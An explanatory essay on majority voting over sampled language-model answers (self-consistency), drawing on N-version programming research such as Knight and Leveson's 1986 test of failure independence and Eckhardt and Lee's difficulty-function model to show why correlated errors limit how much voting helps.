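# Majority voting over sampled AI outputs and the independence lesson of N-version programming

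## Repeated attempts, voting and the assumption of independence

Majority voting over sampled outputs aims to make a language model's answers more reliable by asking it the same question several times and returning the most common answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts this among the most widely used techniques for improving a trained model's answers at the time of use. Engineers had already used voting for decades, first with computer hardware and then with separately written programs. The case for it has always assumed that the attempts go wrong independently of one another. That assumption is often reasonable for hardware, but it is much less clearly so for programs, and even less for repeated answers from a single model.

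### Three copies and a voter

Hardware engineers call their form of the idea triple modular redundancy. They build three identical copies of a component, give all three the same input, and send the outputs to a small circuit called the voter, which passes on whatever at least two copies agree on. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) credited the concept to the mathematician John von Neumann and analyzed what it could do for space and military computers, which are impractical to maintain during operation. The outputs in their analysis are binary and the number of copies is odd, so a majority always exists. A later NASA design document on spaceborne computers called the scheme popular.

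Three copies help because parts wear out separately. A transistor burning out in one copy doesn't affect the transistors in the other two. Statisticians call this independence. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so learning that A has happened doesn't change the probability of B.

Suppose each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the voter never fails. The system goes wrong if two copies fail or if all three do. A given pair fails while the third copy works with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three fail with probability p³. The total is

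3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each copy fails independently with probability 0.01, a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability 0.000298, or about one time in 3,400. With five copies and a three-out-of-five vote, the failure rate drops to about one in 100,000.

Every multiplication in that calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If the three copies always failed together, the system would fail with probability 0.01, the same as a single copy. Even if each copy still failed 1% of the time but only a tenth of those failures hit all three at once, the system would fail with probability at least 0.001. That is more than three times what the formula predicts, even if the remaining failures never coincided.

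Lyons and Vanderkulk also pointed out that voting makes things worse when a component fails more than half the time. On their account, redundancy greatly improves the reliability of a system that is already good but does little for a bad one. Their example was a computer that has to run for as long as its mean time to failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the computer finishes the run with probability 0.37. Using three copies of the whole machine and voting on their outputs lowers that probability to 0.31. Splitting the machine into 60 modules, then tripling and voting on each one, raises it to 0.95, because such a small module rarely fails during the run.

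### Separately written programs

A component can fail because of a design mistake as well as wear, and every copy of it contains the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in the specification, the design or the code, and three copies of one program will fail on the same inputs in the same way.

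In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a way around this problem. Several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to the others. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output as correct. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that separating the programmers would make identical faults in two versions much rarer. The separation was meant to provide the independence that had come from physics in hardware.

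By the mid-1980s, N-version programming was in use. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control system, which ran two programs on different microprocessors and was disconnected by any lasting difference above a threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals and points around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red when the results differed. Two versions can only reveal that something is wrong, which is enough when the system has a safe state to fall back on, but continuing with a correct output takes at least three.

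Some advocates expected much more. They argued that if the voter catches the errors, each version needs less testing, and two versions can check each other over huge numbers of test cases without anyone working out the correct outputs. One suggestion was that mail-order software from hobbyists would be good enough. All of this depends on versions rarely failing on the same input. The standard analysis made the stronger assumption that versions fail independently, so that, in Knight and Leveson's summary, the system's failure probability shrinks roughly with the N-th power of a single version's. (Strictly, that is the probability that all N versions fail. A vote among three is lost when two fail, which is why the formula above begins with a square.) When Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on 27 versions of one program, they found coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail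 on the same input, far more often than independence predicts.

### Drawing several answers from one model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software running the model can always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same question should then produce the same text each time. Or it can draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A different token early on changes the context for everything after it, so two runs can reason differently and reach different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary. Raising it shifts probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*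 (2025) notes that the drawback of more varied reasoning is less agreement among the final answers.

Each text drawn in this way is a sample. For a given question and setting, each possible final answer has a fixed probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it. Many different texts can end in the same answer, and the self-consistency method uses this.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their prompt contains a few worked examples that reason step by step before stating an answer, which leads the model to do the same. The program then draws samples, 40 per question in their main experiments, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. A parser extracts the final answer from each sample (for arithmetic, the first number after "The answer is")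 and discards the reasoning. The program returns the most common answer. In the paper's example, an arithmetic problem about selling eggs, two of the three samples reach $18 by different reasoning and the third contains a mistake, so the vote returns $18.

Majority voting gives each sample one vote. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had given the text, adjusted for length, but accuracy hardly changed. The model had assigned nearly the same probability to all its outputs, so the weights carried little information about which were right.

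The method rests on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when varied, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, so the wrong answers should scatter. They call the method a kind of "self-ensemble" because all the votes come from a single model. The equivalent in N-version programming would be one programmer writing every version on different days.

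Counting votes also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, point out that exact string matching breaks down for code, summaries and long explanations, where two outputs can mean the same thing in different words. They replace it with a learned measure of similarity. N-version programming has less trouble here because its voter compares the programs' results rather than their code, although rounding can still make two correct programs disagree in the last decimals.

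Best-of-n is the main alternative to majority voting. A program draws n samples and a selector picks one. The selector can be a test suite that runs each candidate program, a proof checker, another call to a language model, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites Cobbe and colleagues (2021) for the use of a trained scorer. Best-of-n can return a correct answer that appears in only one sample, which a vote would discard, but a poor selector can also pass over an answer that nearly all the samples share. Some methods combine voting with best-of-n. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) describes one that adds up the reward scores of all the samples with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

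### Majority and plurality

Self-consistency is loosely called "majority vote", but it requires only a plurality. A majority is more than half of the votes, while a plurality is more votes than any other answer received. If ten samples give 18 four times, 26 three times and three other numbers once each, self-consistency returns 18, which has a plurality but no majority. Ties need a separate rule. *COMED* (2026), a study of systems that combine several models, takes whichever of the tied answers appeared first. The distinction between majority and plurality also arose in research on N-version programming. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance*, an experiment with twenty versions, compared strict majority voting with consensus voting, which accepts the largest group of agreeing outputs, and judged consensus voting usually the better choice.

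A plurality vote can return the correct answer even when most of the votes are wrong. The outcome depends on the modal answer, the single answer the model is most likely to give. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* proves that the vote converges on the modal answer as the number of samples grows, and bounds how fast this happens. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. The model is wrong on 70% of draws, but by the bound, a vote over 100 samples returns the correct answer with probability at least 0.967.

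If the correct answer still has a probability of 0.3 but one wrong answer has 0.4, the same theorem caps the chance that the vote is right at 0.49 with 100 samples and at less than 0.001 with 1,000. A single sample is right 30% of the time. When the most likely answer is wrong, enough extra samples make a wrong result nearly certain. Accuracy therefore cannot rise monotonically with the number of samples on every question, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods, lists this as a property of self-consistency.

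### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics of majority voting between two options in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind. His theorem assumes that one option is correct, that each voter chooses it with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to decide correctly than a smaller one (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes a correct decision less likely, and the best jury has one member. The two-out-of-three formula is the three-voter case, but its p is the probability that a voter is wrong.

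*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies the theorem to a person who consults several AI systems. With fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time, and a coin toss to settle ties, the majority has a 0.938 probability of being right before the votes are known. If the votes split 8 to 6, that probability drops to 0.845, the same as for two advisers who agree. Under independence, only the margin matters because the other twelve votes cancel out.

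Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, are skeptical that real groups often meet both conditions at once, because they see a fundamental tension between voters' competence and their independence. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because it rests on unjustified premises. A jury illustrates the tension. The shared evidence that makes most jurors right in most trials will mislead most of them together in a trial where that evidence is misleading.

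Generating samples from a language model separately does not guarantee that they fail independently, as Condorcet's second condition requires. Each run starts afresh from the same question, with no access to what the others produced. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment also worked separately, under instructions not to discuss the project with one another, and their programs still did not fail independently. Whether voting over samples from one model can be relied on therefore depends on whether the model is right more often than not on the question at hand, or at least gives the correct answer more often than any other, and on whether one sample's failure on an input makes the others more likely to fail on it too.

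## Knight and Leveson's test of independence in 1986

Before 1986, researchers had found faults common to separately written programs, but their experiments could not show how often versions fail together. In two of them, the experimenters took agreement between two versions as proof that both were right, so they could miss an error common to both. Knight and Leveson planned their experiment around a statistical test of independence, which required many versions, a very large number of inputs, and a way to find the correct output without relying on the versions.

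### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Graduate students and final-year undergraduates wrote the programs for their computer science classes, with nine programs from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine. They all worked from the same specification for a program that decides whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane and checks them against fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results according to further inputs to make the launch decision.

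The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in an experiment with three versions. The specification had proved ambiguous in that experiment, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to their students. The students programmed in Pascal and could consult textbooks or mathematicians. They sent their questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

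Each student had fifteen sample inputs with correct outputs for debugging. A finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program, and they wanted to study the faults that programs shared.

They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, using fifteen computers intermittently between May and September 1984. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false values: the launch decision and 240 intermediate results. Knight and Leveson compared these with the output of a 28th program, the "gold" program, which had already gone through several million test cases at the Research Triangle Institute. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 values wrong. The comparison could not have detected an error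 common to all 28 programs, but such an error could only have made the count of coincident failures too low.

A million inputs is a lot for a program of this kind. Each one represents an unusual radar event, and if such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

### How often the versions failed together

Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and even the worst succeeded on 99%. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

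The test of independence starts from these individual failure rates. Suppose version i fails on a random input with probability pᵢ. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all 27 versions, of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). What remains, P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more fail on the same input. Over n = 1,000,000 inputs, the number K of coincident failures should then follow a binomial distribution with mean nP_more. Knight and Leveson measured how many standard deviations the actual count lay from that mean:

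z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more)).

If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, coincident failures would have been expected on 126 or 127 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which gave z = 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

The tenfold excess is an average over all joint failures, and it is much larger when more versions fail together. If the versions failed independently, three or more should fail together less than once in a million inputs. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

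The overlap is even more striking for some individual pairs. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written in Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed 936 times in total, so the expected number of coincident failures would be about 0.3 if the two versions failed independently.

### What a vote among three versions gains

Rejecting independence does not show how much voting helps. Knight (1986) notes in *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* that the test of independence included no attempt to measure the gain in reliability. However, the published counts are detailed enough to calculate that gain.

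There are 2,925 ways to choose three versions out of 27. If k versions fail on an input, the number of trios in which at least two members fail is C(k,2) × (27 − k) + C(k,3), where C(k,2) and C(k,3) are the numbers of ways to choose two or three of the k. If four versions fail, for example, there are 6 × 23 + 4 = 142 such trios. Adding these counts over all 1,255 inputs and dividing by 2,925 gives the failure rate of the average trio. The same method gives the rate at which both members of an average pair fail.

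| System | Failures per million inputs, observed | Failures per million inputs, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Two versions, both failing | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three versions, at least two failing | 37 | 1.1 |

A two-out-of-three vote cut the failure rate about 19-fold, but it would have cut it more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. The voted system therefore failed over thirty times as often as an engineer who assumed independence would have calculated, though still far less often than a typical single program.

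Other published figures agree with this calculation. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give failure rates of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three. In a follow-up paper, they put the gain from three versions at a factor of 20 to 50, according to van der Meulen's *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008).

Failure rates varied widely around the average. Version 22 accounted for half of all the failures, and eight of the 27 programs individually failed less often than the average trio did. Anyone who could identify one of those eight would not have needed a vote. But all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, and a program with version 22's failure rate would pass 200 random tests about one time in seven, assuming the test cases resemble the later inputs. Much of the benefit of voting here is protection against unknowingly picking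 a bad program.

### The mistakes the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs. In their preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and they describe two of these shared faults in detail.

Four students made the mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Because of rounding, all the students had to use a supplied function that compared numbers only to a limited precision. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when precision is limited. Near zero degrees, for instance, the cosine hardly changes (the cosine of one degree is 0.99985), so the function can find two different angles equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

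The other was a mistake in geometry. The program has to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way is to look at the angle they form at one of the points. If they do lie on a line, the angle is zero when that point is at an end and 180 degrees when it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The rest of their algorithms differed, so the mistake caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, but the first version failed on all 37 of the inputs where the second did.

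The same mistake can therefore produce mostly separate failures, as with the cosines. Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same input. In their reply, Knight and Leveson explain that many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. This puzzled them until they realized that the faults were connected by what the programs were computing for that particular input, rather than by any one faulty statement. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1986) devoted a separate report to the faults.

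Knight and Leveson attribute the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the angle fault to a poor understanding of geometry, and blame neither on the specification. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, quotes a fellow member of a system safety mailing list who instead sees the neglected boundary cases as a sign of an incomplete specification. That view is hard to reconcile with the angle fault. Whether three points lie on a line is unambiguous, so a specification that requires a test for this does not need to list the ways it can happen.

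*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that in other experiments the specification was often the main problem. In a German experiment with three versions of a reactor protection program, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but these accounted for 10 of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the ordinary coding mistakes but left most of the misunderstandings that came from the specification.

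Knight and Leveson suggest that something similar may have happened in their own experiment, because compilers and tests may be better at catching slips peculiar to one programmer than misconceptions that many share. They also hypothesize that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places, an idea developed mathematically in later sections. Every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared campus does not explain the result.

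### The critics and the reply

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem and might not extend to others. The programs were also small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, whereas many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components. They did not conclude that N-version programming fails. A system might still reach the reliability it needs with more versions, provided the engineers calculate that reliability with a model that allows for coincident errors. They advised holding off on using the method in crucial systems until there was more evidence. The journal version, as they later quoted it, limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence.

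Even so, the paper drew years of criticism, nearly all of it from Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them publicly in 1990.

Much of the argument was about how the programs were developed. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers, and he conjectured that a rigorous development method would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method Avizienis had published, which at the time meant writing N versions independently. Their programs were also better than the ones their critics had published figures for. In one of Kelly's experiments, the average version failed on 27% of inputs and the average trio on 20%. Knight and Leveson conceded that the comparison may be unfair, because Kelly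 may have chosen difficult inputs.

Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were inadequate for such software but said the 200 cases were never meant as the main test. The students had already tested their own programs, and the acceptance test only ensured each version was fit for the experiment. Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would have helped much with the shared faults. Shimeall and Leveson had compared methods on eight versions of another program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. A person who makes up test cases may overlook the same things as the programmer.

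The critics had limited grounds to object to the use of students, because their own six-version experiment at UCLA also used them, although those students worked in pairs, over the summer, and for pay. Knight and Leveson also mention an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed on the same inputs as that of a Virginia student with none. They suggest that students might, if anything, make more random errors than professionals. But one experienced programmer is an anecdote and the suggestion about random errors is a guess, so none of this settles how versions by professional teams would behave.

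The critics also said the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for the flight-control program at UCLA. Knight and Leveson answered that programs of around 500 and 1,300 lines are both tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification left less room for diversity because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. They had deliberately left instructions on how to solve the problem out of their own specification. This seems to me the strongest part of their reply, because the critics acknowledge in their own papers that the UCLA specification limited diversity.

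Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voted system fails only if a majority of versions produce similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority failed. They replied that a system that has to deliver an output and delivers none has also failed. Their colleague Margosis had also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values, with identical results.

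Finally, the critics said that their own results were different. In the UCLA experiment, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. But different faults can make two versions fail on the same input. The UCLA papers reported no failure rates and no test of independence, so they could neither confirm nor contradict the 1986 result.

Bishop raised a doubt about the launch problem itself. Its specification combines many conditions with a logical OR, which gives "true" if any of its inputs is true. If a program gets one condition wrong while another condition in the same OR is true, the result is still "true" and the error stays hidden. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. So even if the internal errors of two versions are independent, their visible failures will coincide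 about 1/P times as often as independence predicts, where P is the probability that a correct program gets "false" from that OR. If P is one tenth, they coincide about ten times as often.

Bishop estimates that masking could raise coincident failures in the launch problem by a factor of 10 to 100, which would make the problem something of a worst case. Masking probably does not explain all the coincident failures. Versions 8 and 20 failed together about a thousand times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and two programmers who both forget the 180-degree case can produce versions that fail together without masking.

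### Later experiments

NASA sponsored a larger experiment on a different problem, with little scope for masking. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied twenty versions of an aerospace program that computes acceleration from a set of sensors, some of which may be faulty. Sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified the versions. The failures were again not independent, and Knight and Leveson point out that Kelly, one of their critics, belonged to the group that found this.

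It is less clear how much voting reduced failures in the NASA experiment. Knight and Leveson's reply lists failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold reduction. Bishop cites an unbiased estimate of only a fourfold reduction. The estimates may differ because of how the analysts averaged over versions and operating modes, since results varied enormously between trios. Depending on the mode, 60% to 80% of trios masked every failure, while the worst tenth reduced the failure rate by 20% or less. Two of the faults that often coincided were different, but both were in the module that detects faulty sensors, so both tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed.

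The critics' point about development methods has some support. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, another study of twenty equivalent programs, found seven shared faults among 61, one of which affected as many as 14 components. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Lyu and colleagues followed the stricter method in a later flight-control experiment. Bishop reports that their programs had about 0.5 faults per thousand lines after one round of acceptance testing, compared with 3 in Knight and Leveson's programs. After a second round, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults.

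But better programs are not necessarily more independent. After the first round of testing, the average trio in that flight-control experiment was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, compared with 19 times in Knight and Leveson's data. Counting the voting system's ability to correct errors in a version while it runs raises the figure to 58. Bishop attributes the good performance largely to the quality of the programs, which contained fewer common faults.

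Evidence from commercial software, written by professionals, is mixed. Van der Meulen describes a four-year study in which Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave the same data to nine packages for processing seismic measurements. The results differed in the first or second decimal place, and the differences were not random. Ilir Gashi reviewed bug reports for four database servers and found very few bugs that affected more than one product and none that caused failures in more than two. Neither study gives a failure rate for a voted system.

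To study far more programs, van der Meulen used the Online Judge, a website that publishes programming problems and automatically checks the solutions people submit. He collected more than 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analyzed 36,123 programs for one problem alone.

He considered pairs rather than majority votes, so a failure could go undetected only if both programs failed. For reliable programs, using a pair reduced the probability of an undetected failure roughly 100-fold on average. The counts above imply a reduction in the same general range, 54-fold, for Knight and Leveson's programs. Independence would give a much larger reduction, 10,000-fold for two programs that each fail once in 10,000 inputs.

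Failures were close to independent for unreliable programs. This is partly arithmetic, since two programs that each fail on half of all inputs, for example, can fail together at most twice as often as independence predicts. It also fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that the peculiar mistakes disappear first and the common ones remain. Writing the two programs in different languages helped a little more, but not by much when the languages were C, C++ and Pascal.

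These programs also have weaknesses as evidence. They are even smaller than Knight and Leveson's, the programmers were mostly between 18 and 25 years old, and nobody controlled whether they worked alone. The programmers could also resubmit until the website accepted their solution, which is not how companies debug software. But the collection is broader, covering many problems with contributors from all over the world.

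In 2001, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote in *Modelling software design diversity* that there was clear evidence of some gain from diverse versions, but no agreement on its size and no justification for assuming independence. The remaining question is whether the gain is worth the money. Hatton, who also reanalyzed the data from the 27 programs, argued that several versions can still beat one good version. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) likewise judge that diversity appears to offer more than trying to write a single highly reliable program. On Knight and Leveson's numbers, a team with one version would have to cut its failure rate 19-fold to match the average trio, which would be hard to achieve through extra testing.

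Three versions cost more than one, however, so a fair comparison would spend the same amount on each approach. According to Knight, the planners of the NASA experiment originally wanted to test whether fault-tolerant software is more reliable than ordinary software developed at the same cost. They gave up because the budget would not pay for enough programs of both kinds, and measured how the versions failed instead.

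## Why separate attempts fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson suggested that different programmers go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the mathematics of this idea the year before in a memorandum from NASA's Langley Research Center, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They proved that if some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even when the programmers have no contact. Their argument also applies to attempts that aren't programs, and it fits repeated samples from a language model even better.

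### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Each condition occurs half the time, and within either condition the two tosses are independent. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so independent coins would both land tails 25% of the time. These coins both land tails 26% of the time (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26), because tails on one coin makes the 0.6 condition more likely, which raises the chance of tails on the other.

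For software, the coins are programs, the condition is the input, and tails is a failure. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input x. This is the proportion of all programs people might have written from the specification that would fail on x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ the difficulty function.

Now let the input vary as well. Write E[·] for an average over inputs, counting each input as often as it occurs in use. A single version then fails with probability p = E[θ]. Next, draw two versions separately. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the programmers had no contact, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

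P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − p². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result for two versions:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, two attempts would both fail with probability p². The variance term adds to this unless the difficulty θ is the same for practically every input, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than p². In Knight and Leveson's data, the variance term accounts for nearly all the joint failures of the average pair of programs.

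A low failure rate does not make failures independent. Programs that almost never fail can still fail together on the same few inputs, whereas programs that each had a 40% chance of failing on every input would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee thought that inputs were unlikely to be equally difficult in most applications, and pointed out that anyone who puts an average failure rate into the independence formula is assuming that they are, knowingly or not.

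Dividing the joint failure rate by p gives the probability that the second version fails on an input where the first one has:

P(second fails | first failed) = p + Var(θ)/p.

The first failure is evidence that the input is hard. Someone who already knew exactly how hard the input was would learn nothing more from that failure about whether the second version will fail. So even if the teams work in perfect separation, their versions fail independently only given the input, and the failures are dependent when the input is unknown. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complains that builders of fault-tolerant systems had used "independent" loosely for the work of the teams, the resulting programs and the failures, as if independence in one guaranteed it in the next.

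### Why samples from one model fit the theory

Project managers can try to keep programming teams apart, but they can't be sure that no information passes between them. Separate samples from a language model have no contact with each other. With a fixed prompt and fixed settings, every sample on question x is wrong with the same probability θ(x), the total probability of all the wrong answers. Samples therefore fail independently on any given question, but across questions of varying difficulty, one sample's failure makes it much more likely that another sample on the same question will fail.

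The temperature setting affects θ. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so θ(x) is either 0 or 1 and a vote among any number of samples is no better than one sample. Voting among three hardware copies with the same design mistake fails for the same reason. Raising the temperature moves θ away from 0 and 1 for some questions, so a vote can then give a different result from a single sample, but some questions are still harder than others.

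Littlewood discusses a hardware model by Hughes that is closer to sampling in one respect than Eckhardt and Lee's model. In Littlewood's example, an emergency cooling system has two pumps. A pump can fail today under the same conditions in which it worked yesterday, and harsh conditions make every pump more likely to fail. A finished program, however, either always fails on a given input or always succeeds, so θ(x) in Eckhardt and Lee's model reflects uncertainty about which program somebody will write.

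For programs, the formulas therefore give an average over all the teams a manager might have hired, and a particular trio can be much better or worse than that average, as Knight and Leveson's trios were. A language model, however, draws new samples for every question, so E[θ²] is the long-run rate at which two samples from that particular model fail together. Anyone can estimate θ(x) for a question by running the model on it many times and counting the wrong answers. Littlewood and colleagues thought such an estimate was unlikely to be practical for programs, because it would require many separately developed versions.

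Programs also differ in quality, so a version that has failed on one input is more likely than average to fail on another. This doesn't apply to samples. The third sample on one question has no special connection to the third sample on the next, so there is no bad version to find and discard.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes slips in reasoning, which vary from sample to sample, from gaps in knowledge, which produce the same error every time. A question where slips are likely may have a θ of 0.2 or 0.4, while a question about a fact the model lacks may have a θ close to 1. The paper reviews other people's results and does not measure how common each kind of question is.

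### Voting on an invented population of questions

Imagine a population of questions in which 90% are easy, 8% are moderate and 2% are hard. A single sample fails with probability 0.02 on an easy question, 0.4 on a moderate one and 0.9 on a hard one. The mean failure rate is

p = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.068,

or 6.8%. Two samples both fail with probability E[θ²] = 0.029, more than six times the 0.0046 that independence predicts. A single failure raises the probability that the next sample fails from 6.8% to 43%. This is because a failed sample has only a 26% chance of having come from an easy question, although easy questions make up 90% of the total.

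For a vote among N samples, Eckhardt and Lee's method applies the independence formula at each level of difficulty and then averages the results. If each question has only two possible answers, the vote fails whenever most of the samples do, so with three samples it fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on a question of difficulty θ.

| Questions | Share | One sample fails | Vote of three fails | Contribution to the vote's failure rate |
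|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 8% | 40% | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| Hard | 2% | 90% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| All | 100% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The vote fails on 4.9% of questions, whereas putting the 6.8% average into the independence formula gives 1.3%. Voting almost eliminates failures on the easy questions, where a single sample was already usually right. It helps only a little on the moderate questions and slightly raises the failure rate on the hard ones.

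More samples help, but slowly. The failure rate is 4.5% with five samples, 4.0% with eleven and 2.8% with 41. If the samples failed independently, it would be about 0.003% with eleven and practically zero with 41. With ever more samples, the majority becomes certain to be right on the easy and moderate questions, where θ is below one half, and certain to be wrong on the hard ones, where θ is above one half. The failure rate therefore can't fall below 2%, the share of inputs with θ above one half. This limit is the voting floor. (Inputs with θ of exactly one half add half their share to the floor, because the vote on them is equally likely to succeed or fail however many samples are taken.)

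The gap can be large even without a floor. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they invented populations of programs too. In one, about 99% of inputs caused no failures, and no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. The mean failure rate was 2 in 10,000. Voting among five versions reduced it roughly a hundredfold, whereas independence predicted a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, rather than the five that independence predicted.

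They also proved that if θ never exceeds one half, the average voted system is at least as good as a single version. Without that condition, an intermediate number of votes can be best, and one of their populations did best with seven versions. As a simpler example, suppose 5% of questions have a θ of 0.1, another 5% have a θ of 0.6, and the model always gets the rest right. A single sample fails on 3.5% of questions and a vote of three on 3.4%. With seven samples the failure rate rises to 3.6%, and it eventually approaches 5%. The first few votes remove most of the failures on the easier questions, after which extra votes mainly make the wrong answer more likely to win on the harder ones.

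Variation in difficulty also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If three samples each failed independently 6.8% of the time, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 2,600 cases. In the invented population, still with two possible answers, it is wrong about once in 45. Most of these errors come from the 2% of questions that are hard, where all three samples are usually wrong.

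### Many possible answers

On a yes-or-no question, all wrong samples give the same answer. When a question has many possible answers, wrong samples can differ, so θ alone no longer determines the result of a large vote.

With enough samples, a plurality vote returns the most probable answer, even if that answer's probability is below one half. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and fourteen wrong answers have 0.05 each. A vote over 100 samples is then right more than 99.9% of the time, although θ, the probability that a single sample is wrong, is 0.7. If one wrong answer instead has 0.40 and six others have 0.05 each, θ is still 0.7, but the vote is right only about 11% of the time.

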